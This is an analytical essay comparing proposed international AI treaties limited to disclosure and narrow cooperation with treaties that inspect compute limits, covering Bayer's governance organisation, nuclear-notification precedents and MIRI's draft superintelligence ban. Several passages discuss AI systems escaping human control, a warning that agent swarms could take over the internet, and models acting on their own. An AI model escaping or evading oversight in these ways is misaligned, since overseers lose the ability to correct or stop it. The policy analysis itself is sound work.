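# International AI treaties limited to transparency and narrow cooperation: how they compare with inspected limits and pooled development

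## What a transparency-and-cooperation treaty commits its members to

International AI treaties are agreements, mostly still proposed, under which states would take on legal duties about how they and their companies develop and use artificial intelligence. Recent proposals mainly concern frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Training one takes so much compute (processing power, measured in operations or in chips and time) that only a few companies do it, most of them in the United States and China.

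A minimal treaty commits its members to disclose specified information and cooperate on narrowly defined tasks, without pooling money, compute, staff, models or technology. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, sketched a global organisation of this kind, and the US–China dialogue and incident channel reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (2026) come close to a two-country version. Other proposals would require much more of states. Some would cap or ban certain kinds of AI development and send inspectors to check, while others would have states build AI together or share it out.

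### Why governments want any agreement

The plainest reason for a treaty is that harm from AI crosses borders. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues point to systems that can reinvent dangerous chemicals or scan software for weaknesses, which a criminal group in one country can use against people in another. They also worry about accidents, because people are tempted to deploy more capable systems where a failure would be serious. A government that regulates its own companies well may still suffer from misuse or accidents abroad.

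*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025) puts the number of documented AI incidents at about 400 in 2019 and over 7,900 in 2024. The count comes from an OECD monitor, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that such databases work from news articles. The count should therefore be discounted, because it partly reflects how much the press writes about AI.

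Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, is a different worry. Rivals can share this worry because a system that nobody controls benefits neither side. It already appears in Chinese policy documents, according to the World Internet Conference.

Transparency is also meant to reduce fear between rivals, since a state that cannot see what the other side is building may assume the worst and rush its own work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets out a staged path to a strict treaty, justifies its early transparency measures partly by the danger that one country will mistake another's fast AI progress for preparation for an attack. Bucknall and colleagues find a similar motive behind the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other's unarmed aircraft survey their territory.

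These worries call for different remedies. A prompt warning helps once an accident has begun, but it does much less for a government that thinks its rival is about to pull ahead. That government would want to know what the rival is training long before anything goes wrong.

### Treaties, political declarations and protocols

The UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* gives four conditions for a treaty. The parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, they must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law must govern the text, and the text must be in writing. A text's title does not determine whether it is a treaty, and the 1984 Joint Declaration of Britain and China on Hong Kong is one. Usually, however, states choose the word "declaration" because they want to announce aims without binding themselves, and Justice Canada notes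 that states do not sign and ratify such texts (to ratify is to confirm formally that a treaty binds the state). A declaration can also be a routine report of a specified activity or facility, made before it starts or at fixed intervals. A minimal treaty would require many declarations of this second kind, so the non-binding kind is better called a political declaration.

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which states adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster, shows roughly what binding force adds. A party that conceals a reactor accident from its neighbours breaks the law, whereas a government that ignores a political declaration faces only embarrassment. A party that thinks another has broken the convention can take the dispute to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, and a party that wants to leave must give a year's notice. Neither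 constraint is very strong, because a state may opt out of the court clause when it joins and nobody can stop it leaving.

Most international texts on AI so far are non-binding. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that works through robots and other machines, describes China's 2024 Shanghai Declaration and 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan this way. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that non-binding agreements will come first, because negotiating and ratifying a convention is slow and, on many AI questions, impossible for now.

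A binding treaty may still require little of its members. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls it a treaty, but the provisions reported in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) are broad aims, such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, and include no duty to report anything.

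A secretariat is the permanent staff that receives reports and runs a treaty's daily business. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new AI bodies, distinguishes secretariats, which mostly support a treaty, from full organisations such as the World Health Organization. A protocol is a later agreement attached to a treaty that adds duties for the states that accept it. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which added specific obligations on ozone-depleting substances to a framework convention that states had concluded two years earlier.

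### A scale of commitments

A state can commit itself to more or less, and the steps run roughly in order of what they cost it.

| Step | What a member must do | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | Send officials to meetings on AI risks | Some time, and the freedom to ignore the subject |
| Notify incidents | Warn other members promptly when something dangerous has happened or may happen | The option of keeping an accident quiet |
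| Declare activities | Report specified activities or facilities on schedule, even when nothing has gone wrong | Secrecy about the existence, timing or size of what it reports |
| Accept verification | Let others check its reports against independent evidence | Some control over what outsiders see |
| Accept limits | Stay under an agreed ceiling or observe a ban | The freedom to build whatever it can |
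| Pool resources | Put money, compute, staff, models or technology into a common project or fund | Sole control of those resources, and perhaps a lead |

The nuclear convention is the clearest model of the second step. It covers accidents whose radioactive release has crossed, or may cross, a border and could matter for another state's safety. The state concerned must notify states that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear body. The first message gives the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location. Later messages identify the facility, the assumed or established cause, the character of the release, and the protective measures taken or planned. Each member keeps a contact point open around the clock. If a state marks the follow-up data as confidential, recipients may not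 use them freely. Members can choose whether to report accidents without cross-border effects. The convention came into force within about a month of its adoption, and OECD-NEA's summary lists 136 parties.

Declarations commit members to more, because members have to make them even in ordinary times. Ho and colleagues mention proposals for developers to register large training runs, and compare this kind of self-reporting with the Paris climate agreement.

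At either step, members can also do small tasks together. *Physical AI* lists shared incident categories, event records that different countries' systems can read, cross-border safety notices and coordinated corrective updates. None of these requires members to regulate AI in the same way. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on their AI governance, checks for similar measures, including membership of computer-emergency networks, agreements with other countries to share information on AI risks, joint safety notices and multinational exercises with AI scenarios.

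Verification can be mild or intrusive. In the mildest form, a member answers questions about its own report, as the nuclear convention already requires so far as is reasonably practicable. Ho and colleagues describe stronger forms, in which an organisation checks whether a country has adopted the right rules, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety, or goes further and inspects large data centres, on the pattern of IAEA safeguards. They expect agreement to get harder the more intrusive the verification is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that two verification tools, on-chip metering of compute and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, do not yet exist in a form that regulators could rely on.

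A treaty can include inspections without setting limits. Open Skies let members observe each other from the air, using certified sensors of a fixed resolution, without capping anyone's forces. An AI treaty could likewise check that declarations are true without limiting how much anyone may build, and it would still be minimal. It stops being minimal at the fifth step, where members accept a ceiling. Familiar examples of ceilings come from arms control, including the US–Soviet treaties on anti-ballistic missiles and on strategic offensive arms that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites.

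States do not have to take these steps in order. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a staged path that puts limited declarations before secure channels between senior US and Chinese officials, and reaches a formal agreement only at the fourth stage. The United States and Russia pooled resources in the International Space Station without first accepting limits on their space programmes. Some schemes take several steps at once. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) combines a monitoring agency, a bar on selling advanced chips to states without certified regulation, and a joint frontier project among US allies. Access to the chips would be the main reason to join.

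### Where information turns into a resource

A treaty that commits its members to share information but pool nothing needs a way to tell sharing from pooling. As a rough test, a member is only sharing information if the recipient learns about that member's conduct, and is pooling if the recipient becomes able to do something it could not do before. Some information does both, which makes the following four cases hard to classify.

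A minimal treaty can require members to agree on what to test models for and to report results in a common form, but a duty to share the techniques that draw out a model's peak performance would be a transfer of technology. Evaluators use these techniques to find the most dangerous performance a model is capable of, but the techniques can also make models more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which raised performance on many tasks and is now in the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A good test for a dangerous skill also gives anyone who wants that skill a way to measure progress towards it. Bucknall and colleagues see less danger in sharing agreed procedures, because these mostly write down what both sides already know. Research on verification is also fairly safe to share, since it is largely used to confirm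 claims a developer has already made. Governments may soon have to decide what to share, as the US–China talks are to cover the assessment of advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

States can agree to help each other after an accident without pooling their experts, as they did in the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a companion to the notification convention. A member that receives a request for help must promptly decide whether it can assist and report its decision. It must also tell the IAEA, within its capabilities, which experts and equipment it could make available and on what financial terms, but it need not send anyone. If it does send people, it may ask to be reimbursed, it keeps ownership of its equipment, and both sides protect confidential information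 they learn in the process. An AI treaty could copy all of these terms and remain minimal, but a standing duty to supply engineers on demand would go beyond narrow cooperation.

Members that fund a secretariat are pooling money, but a treaty that banned all pooling would have no staff to run it. A sensible rule would therefore allow dues that keep the reporting system going and exclude a fund that buys research or compute. The nuclear conventions mostly avoided this issue by giving the work to the IAEA, which already existed. Even so, the assistance convention has the agency supply resources for a first assessment of an accident, which is a small form of pooling.

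Access for foreign evaluators is the hardest case. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that outsiders working with an advanced model may copy its weights (the numbers that training produces, and in effect the model itself), collect its outputs to imitate it, or work out how to build another. The risk depends on the depth of access. Many tests need only an interface for sending questions and reading answers, while research into a model's inner workings needs the weights. Bucknall and colleagues add that joint testing can also expose the evaluators' own systems. A minimal treaty can therefore require members to report what their own evaluators find, while leaving them free to invite foreign ones. Compulsory access to an unreleased model falls outside the definition of such a treaty because it lets other members use the model or, if it includes the weights, gives them the model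 itself.

### Four institutional models and what a minimal treaty could do

Ho and colleagues divide the governance of advanced AI into eight functions and group them under four hypothetical institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to assess opportunities and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance, following precedents from civil aviation and the IAEA. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or build leading AI systems and spread access to them, somewhat as Gavi does with vaccines. An AI Safety Project would be a research centre with its own compute, engineers and access to models, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN.

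Of the treaty's parts, the commission is the closest to existing already. According to the World Internet Conference, the UN General Assembly has adopted terms of reference for an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. It did this by resolution, without a treaty.

| Function | Institution in the 2023 paper | Could a minimal treaty perform it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support safety research | Safety Project | Only by exchanging findings |
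| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Commission | Yes, with members' reports as evidence |
| Develop frontier AI | Collaborative | No |
| Distribute and enable access to AI | Collaborative | No |
| Set safety norms and standards | Governance Organization | For reporting, incident categories and test procedures; not for how much members may build |
| Support implementation of standards | Governance Organization | Advice, yes; funds or equipment, no |
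| Monitor compliance | Governance Organization | Only with the duty to report |
| Control inputs such as compute | Governance Organization | No, though members could declare what they hold |

The paper also rates each function against four objectives. For managing geopolitical risk, it gives a clear "yes" only to monitoring compliance and controlling inputs, and a minimal treaty can do little of the first and none of the second. Such a treaty does better on safe development and use, where consensus-building, standards and help with implementation all get a "yes".

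Those ratings are matters of judgement, and the list of eight functions leaves out warning other states about an incident, which would be most of what a minimal treaty does. *International AI Institutions* divides the field into seven models, one of which, stabilisation and emergency response, could include such warnings. A warning that stops one government from mistaking another's accident for an attack should count as managing geopolitical risk, even if the race between them continues.

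## The case for a minimal treaty

One possible argument for a minimal treaty is that rivals will sign nothing stronger. Bayer, who works on media law and international law in Budapest, made a broader case in July 2025. She proposed a treaty that would address a particular danger and omit the values that divide states, and she explained why governments that agree on little else might still accept it. Bayer (2026) reworked the plan in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, giving it a new name, two crisis bodies and tighter limits on vetoes.

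### From shared values to a shared danger

Bayer compares states on two scales. One runs from liberal to illiberal government, and the other from favouring elites and corporations to putting social well-being first. A country's place on one scale does not determine its place on the other. Western European countries, for instance, are close to the United States on political freedom but further away on corporate power. Bayer concludes that a treaty written in the terms of either scale has little chance of being generally accepted.

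She therefore looks for a harm that every government would fear, and settles on an autonomous AI that has escaped control. She excludes job losses and threats to freedom because governments will choose remedies that suit their politics. She compares an escaped AI to an alien invasion, which might lead governments to set aside their feuds, and calls this starting point "level zero". The treaty would deal with the technical work of avoiding that outcome and would contain no constitutional or human-rights language. She concedes that even this goal involves a value judgement, since it assumes that human life and civilisation are worth preserving, and a company might accept a small risk of extinction for a likely profit.

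The last step in the argument is that, because most people treat the danger as remote, governments should feel they give up little by agreeing on it, especially if they need not share resources.

Bayer also says the treaty is a means to her primary aim, peaceful cooperation on AI, which could later widen through optional protocols. By that standard, the treaty could succeed if rivals got used to working together, even if it did little to prevent a catastrophe. A government that joined for protection would judge it more strictly.

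### The proposed organisation

The Global AI Treaty Organisation, or GAITO, would run a signalling and oversight system for the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. Bayer leaves open what members would have to report. GAITO would also set basic safety requirements, worded broadly enough that independent working groups could keep the technical standards up to date. It would have a crisis response mechanism for when an AI system acts against human intentions. In the 2026 version, this mechanism becomes a Rapid-Response Operative Body and a Scientific Crisis Board, which could meet within hours and draw on information from national authorities.

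Governments would have a prominent role and a veto over the basic ethical standards, though Bayer later restricted the veto so that they could not use it to block technical enforcement. She had compared four existing bodies, including the IAEA and the World Trade Organization, and found that the quick and adaptable ones tend to lack coercive power, while those with coercive power often become politicised and slow. She proposed a mixed membership to try to get some speed and adaptability along with some coercive power.

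Companies would have seats next to governments, researchers and civil society. Bayer argues that large technology companies already hold a kind of sovereignty through their infrastructure, computing power and data, much as medieval lords did through land. They already lobby governments, and a formal seat would bring some of that lobbying into the open. She also thinks that companies from hostile countries agree on standards faster than their governments do, because they want access to world markets. The United States might like the arrangement, since its companies' seats would add to its influence while states stayed formally equal.

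Many people would object to these seats. Respondents to a Geneva Graduate Institute survey (2026) ranked companies lowest of the actors they assessed for AI governance, largely because of profit motives and a lack of transparency and accountability. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for a "simple framework" built around a US-led forum. Chesterman and Hall (2026) replied in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that neither a handful of companies nor a few powerful states should decide the technology's future. Bayer recognises the danger of capture, and her revised plan includes rotating seats, open nominations, rights of appeal and public comment. It also does not let companies define risk categories alone.

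The treaty needs information from companies, but they can supply it without having a vote. Governments could collect company reports under domestic law and pass them on, as they do under the nuclear notification convention. Company seats therefore seem to be the easiest part of the design to drop.

Bayer wants the EU to take the lead. It has a large market and experienced regulators, and she thinks it is gaining influence as other countries lose trust in the United States. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2026) give some support to this kind of convener in *Moving beyond competition*, where they suggest that countries with technical expertise and good diplomatic networks could act as honest brokers. But companies train few frontier models in the EU, so it has little to disclose in exchange for American or Chinese information. Other governments have also moved first. According to Völkerrechtsblog,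 China formally proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025, the month of Bayer's article, and the founding agreement followed a year later. The United States and China have since arranged their own incident channel, so the EU would now be asking governments to join a third arrangement.

### Whether the proposal stays minimal

Bayer says that members would commit only to transparency and cooperation, but her safety requirements could go well beyond that. Requiring developers to run certain tests and report the results is still a duty to disclose, but forbidding them to release a model that fails is a limit on conduct, and somebody then has to decide whether the model failed. The 2026 version, which Bayer calls "minimalist but enforceable", leans towards limits. Its founding principles cover non-malicious deployment and minimum standards for reducing AGI risk, and offenders could lose their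 place on a register of APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses a model.

Bayer's other two functions are ambiguous in the same way. Oversight might mean reading members' reports or sending inspectors. The crisis bodies would be a form of cooperation if they met and gave advice, but a body that could order a company to shut down a model would have taken over a power of government. She explains how fast these bodies would convene but not what they could order.

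The plan is clearly minimal in the subjects it covers. Its mandate leaves out privacy, bias and market regulation because she sees no prospect of global agreement on them. But a treaty on a narrow subject can still impose heavy duties, for example by banning a single type of AI model.

It is also less clear now that Bayer is proposing a treaty. The proposed body's name, now the International AI Governance Organisation (IAIGO), no longer includes the word "treaty", and she presents enforcement through access to APIs as a way around ratification. But she keeps a founding charter and the government veto. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) uses the same acronym for a separate plan, a treaty body under the United Nations that would regulate AGI development.

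A treaty without the limits on conduct and the enforcement would still include a signalling system, common procedures for testing and reporting, and a crisis line. Most of Bayer's reasoning applies equally well to this smaller treaty, so it still matters whether that reasoning is right.

### Leaving values out

Like Bayer, GPPi, a policy institute in Berlin, blames disagreement over values for the lack of a global agreement. It describes a split between states that stress innovation and security and states that stress regulation and rights. The Council of Europe nevertheless chose the opposite of Bayer's design. In 2022 it began negotiating a binding AI treaty based on human rights, which countries outside Europe can also join. Rights language evidently does not prevent a binding treaty among states that already accept it, but Bayer wants a treaty that includes states that do not.

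She claims that organisations cooperate better when they avoid values, and her main example is the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that writes technical standards, including those behind Wi-Fi. A study listed in her 2026 chapter partly supports this claim. *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (von Ingersleben-Seip, 2023) found that technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones.

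This comparison changes two things at once, because the first group consists of experts rather than governments and its subject is technical rather than ethical. Von Ingersleben-Seip thinks both differences matter, and calls her empirical analysis preliminary. Bayer's organisation would combine the technical subject with government members who hold vetoes, so we can't tell from this finding how well that organisation would work.

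IEEE also does some work on values. *Ethically Aligned Design*, which came out of an IEEE initiative on autonomous systems, lists respect for internationally recognised human rights first among its eight principles. According to a disclaimer, its views are not necessarily those of IEEE, and it doesn't show that the committees writing Wi-Fi standards argue about human rights. Still, IEEE has been able to host the discussion while keeping members in more than 160 countries.

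A purely technical agenda does not prevent rivalry either. In March 2006 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) rejected WAPI, China's encryption standard for wireless networks, in favour of one from IEEE. China had hoped that its own standards would give Chinese companies an advantage. It accused IEEE of conspiracy, intimidation and threats and asked ISO to annul the decision, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *China Accuses US Group of Conspiracy in Wireless Standards Battle* (2006). *More WiFi* (Grimes, 2006) reports that the Chinese side then walked out of the appeal meeting. The dispute was about markets, not human rights, and frontier AI involves far more money.

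In 2019 the US government put pressure on IEEE when it placed export controls on the Chinese company Huawei and 68 of its affiliates and named IEEE in a related rule. IEEE's president wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE President's Column* that the association asked volunteers to keep Huawei employees out of confidential peer review, because sending them unpublished manuscripts might break US law. Huawei employees could still take part in meetings, publishing and standards work. IEEE lifted the restriction after the government clarified its rules and after what the South China Morning Post called a strong backlash from Chinese scientists.

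This episode is fairly encouraging about technical cooperation in general, since most of it continued and the interruption was short. It is less encouraging about disclosure, because the one activity that IEEE suspended was passing confidential information to a rival country's company, and reports on unreleased AI models would involve much the same thing. Unlike a private association, however, governments can write an exemption from their own export rules into a treaty.

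The nuclear notification convention is a better precedent for Bayer than IEEE is. Its members are governments, many of them hostile to one another, and its text covers reactors and radiation without requiring shared political values.

Leaving values out also has a drawback. An AI system that a government uses to oppress its citizens is under control in the treaty's sense, however much harm it does. This matters more if the treaty also covers misuse. Bayer mentions misuse by "reckless authoritarian states" as a danger, though she would presumably invite some of them to join, and the 2026 chapter puts misuse at the centre of the mandate. Members would then have to decide whose use of AI counts as misuse, which is the kind of argument she set out to avoid. A treaty confined to systems that nobody controls would mostly avoid that argument.

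### How cheap compromise over a distant danger really is

Bayer's point about distance resembles an older idea in the study of international institutions. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), Oran Young uses the term "veil of uncertainty" for conditions that make it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect one's interests over time. People then have a reason to accept rules that are fair to everyone, since the rules may end up helping or hurting them. The idea fits a distant loss of control quite well, because nobody knows whose system would fail or who would suffer most.

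The burden of disclosure is much easier to predict. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, would have to produce most of the reports and start at once, so compromise would be easy mainly for countries with little to report.

The belief that loss of control is unlikely also weakens governments' motive to share information. Bayer herself observes that few resources go into preventing it for this reason, and a government that will not spend money on the danger may not give up secrets either. Her argument works for duties that demand almost nothing, such as naming a contact point or agreeing on a form for incident reports, but it gets weaker as the reports reveal more.

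Researchers have tested a similar problem with games about climate catastrophe, in which players pay into a common fund and lose most of their remaining money if the fund misses a target. In an early version, missing the target brought only a chance of this loss. Half of the groups reached the target when that chance was high, but groups generally failed when the risk was no greater than the average contribution needed to avoid it.

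Players also cooperate badly when they do not know the exact target. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which ten-person groups had to contribute enough poker chips to avoid a loss. When the target was known to be 150 chips, 80% of groups succeeded. When groups knew only that it lay between 145 and 155, 40% succeeded, and when the range was 140 to 160, none did.

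Hurlstone and colleagues then ran their own version with 240 people in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could pay in up to $4 in each of ten rounds, and a group that missed the target lost 90% of its members' remaining money. Some groups began knowing only that the target lay between $0 and $240, then learned halfway through that it lay in a narrower range. A warning that narrowed it to $108–132 improved cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably. A vaguer warning of $84–156 did not.

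Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it, so AI resembles the game with the wide range. That counts against the hope that a shared fear will be enough to bring states together. But reports on what frontier models can do, and on how they misbehave, might narrow the range, which seems a better argument for disclosure than the one from distance, though they would have to narrow it a good deal. The players were also members of an Australian university, and none of them could win anything by racing ahead, as states hope to do with AI. In earlier experiments, players cooperated more when facing an uncertain threshold than when facing none, which gives some support to Bayer's choice of a catastrophe over a gradual harm.

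In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (Veiga, 2026) reports this warning and adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed in July that their models had acted on their own. OpenAI's chief executive also spoke of serious risks that month, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). Amodei's timetable is one executive's conditional forecast, and experts still disagree widely about how likely loss of control is (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*).

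Bayer's own view moved in the same direction. In 2025 she called the likelihood relatively low, but by 2026 she described the threats as "no longer theoretical". However, the threats she listed then were misuse, strategic disinformation, military automation and rogue actors. States deliberately inflict some of these on each other, so they are a poor basis for uniting states against a common threat.

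If the danger is near, governments have more reason to want warnings from each other, but they also have more to hide, because the models that might escape control are the most valuable ones. The limited history suggests that governments respond more to a near danger than to a distant one. States adopted the nuclear notification convention months after Chernobyl, and the United States and China announced their incident channel in the same month as Amodei's warning, though the timing does not show that fear of losing control was the cause. Bayer's claim that rivals share a danger is therefore stronger in late 2026 than when she made it, but her claim that compromise requires giving up little is weaker.

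Bayer ends the 2025 article by writing that if nations cannot trust each other enough to cooperate even against this threat, it is a sign that some of them plan to use autonomous AI against their adversaries. But a government might instead refuse because it doubts the danger, expects others to send false reports, or fears that its own reports would help a competitor.

### Other arguments for starting with disclosure

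Bayer's proposal seems to have drawn no published reply, but other writers have proposed a similar first step for different reasons. In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues argue that governments cannot sensibly regulate what they do not understand, and that much of the important work on AI is secret, so shared facts must come before serious regulation. Their observatory, modelled on the UN's climate panel, would keep a standard database of incidents and a register of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects. It would gather data on spending and uses, study the effects on areas such as jobs and health, offer model laws, and publish an annual report with forecasts for the next two or three years.

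Mulgan and colleagues share Bayer's premise that no country benefits from out-of-control AI. But they complain that "wild claims of existential risk" have distracted politicians and the media, while Bayer bases her whole agreement on that risk. Their proposal covers a much wider subject than hers and would impose lighter duties, since their observatory would supply facts and leave decisions to governments. It is therefore closer to a minimal treaty than Bayer's plan, except that they also want rules on giving outsiders access to models.

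Turobov and colleagues recommend starting with shared benefits, through cooperation in agriculture, education, cybersecurity, environmental monitoring and healthcare, without waiting for agreement on broad principles. They hope that success there will carry over to harder subjects. They base this on an analysis of 714 policy documents from the UN, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD, whose approaches they find complementary. But about 70% of these documents come from NATO and the OECD, and China belongs to neither, so the analysis is weak evidence of what rivals would accept. Cybersecurity is the closest of the five fields to frontier AI and probably the one in which states have the most to hide.

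Even people who want strict limits on AI would begin with disclosure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a staged plan in which other countries would join the United States and China in voluntary disclosures before any formal agreement took effect, while researchers built prototype verification tools. Bayer would consider a working disclosure treaty an achievement in itself, but under this plan disclosure would only be preparation for the limits.

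## The case for a body that inspects agreed limits

A minimal treaty lets its members build whatever they like, as long as they report it. That may be enough if the danger comes mostly from surprise or misunderstanding. But if some AI development is dangerous in itself, reporting it only gives other countries warning. To protect themselves, they would need a treaty that bans the work or allows it only on certain conditions.

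After a reactor accident, a warning helps because neighbouring countries still have time to shelter people and check food. The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, thinks that losing control of a sufficiently capable AI would leave no such time. Its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, concerns AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The team believes that present training methods cannot reliably give such a system goals that suit people, and that people could not recover from a failure. It also points out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A government that waited for an alarming report might therefore act too late.

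Limits give each country reason to worry that another is secretly exceeding them, and a cheating country would file the same reports as a compliant one. MIRI's team expects the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. The team wants inspectors because a limit that neither side can check would probably not last long.

The strength of this argument depends on how dangerous AI development is. In a 2023 survey that the team cites, 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The survey measures opinion, and most respondents put the chance below 10%. MIRI answers that no other industry would be allowed to run even a 10% risk of killing everyone. The case for inspection can also rest on the weaker premise that some models may be too dangerous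 to build without permission.

### A ban on large training runs

MIRI's team would limit the number of operations (basic arithmetic steps) that a developer may use to train a model. The table shows the rules and how long a developer would need to reach each limit using Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, at half its peak speed.

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
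|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval | Up to 7 days | Up to 100 seconds |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report in advance, approval and monitoring | 7 days to 2 years | 100 seconds to about 3 hours |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than 2 years | More than about 3 hours |

This would stop frontier development. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, but nobody could add more than 10²³ operations of training to them. Before starting a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to show its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving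 cars.

The team would rather limit what models can do, but it settles for limiting computation because people can measure that in advance. But as developers learn to use computation more efficiently, the amount needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, according to the estimate the team uses. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would not have to report it.

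The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, along with the design of better AI chips. The team admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It hopes to check the ban by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and protecting whistleblowers, and it estimates that the top companies have roughly 5,000 researchers. This looks like the weakest part of the plan because research is easier to hide than a large data centre. The team acknowledges that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new method.

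### Finding and watching the chips

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them if necessary and submit a register of every chip in them. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Companies could keep their chips and run existing models on them. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show whether anyone was training a new model. If inspectors could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

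The team thinks intelligence agencies could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s, but that the search might become quite difficult below 100. It estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. An appendix to MIRI's draft allows two years for finding the smallest clusters, well past the 120-day deadline in the treaty text. That delay is tolerable if small clusters are harmless, but at today's efficiency 100 chips would need about four months to reach the banned level.

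The monitoring is designed to catch training, which leaves another gap. In August 2025, the team judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. If models can do much of that research themselves, inspectors would have to monitor what people use them for, which the team says would require more invasive measures. AI systems have improved a good deal since then, so the draft may already need to include such measures.

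### Who could order an inspection

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work, and either council member could veto its decisions. If a country suspected another of cheating, the accused would have five days to explain itself. The council could then order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

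But the council decides by consensus, and for now its only members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. Inspectors would still be present at declared facilities, but a country that cheated would presumably use an undeclared one. To compensate, the draft has both countries run their own intelligence efforts, forbids members to interfere with each other's satellites, and gives both countries everything the technical body learns.

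An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence. It avoids this deadlock by letting a simple majority of a 15-member council order an inspection. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats, and other countries would elect the remaining ten members. Neither superpower could veto an inspection, so both would have to accept that other countries could outvote them on access to their most sensitive sites. That is probably why MIRI's team gave the two countries more control in the later draft.

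Punishment would start with sanctions, trade restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, even in a country that had never joined. A member could act on credible evidence without waiting for the council, which would review the action afterwards. Here too, the need for consensus would make it hard for the council to rule against the United States or China. The treaty could give smaller countries a real enforcement procedure, but the United States and China would mostly deter each other, as they do already.

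A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. MIRI's team knows of few precedents for such a strict exit clause. The team also notes that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

### A treaty that lets developers continue on conditions

A treaty can limit development without banning it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty under which a developer could train a model above a compute threshold only while auditors judged the risk acceptable. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models and would need both the United States and China as members.

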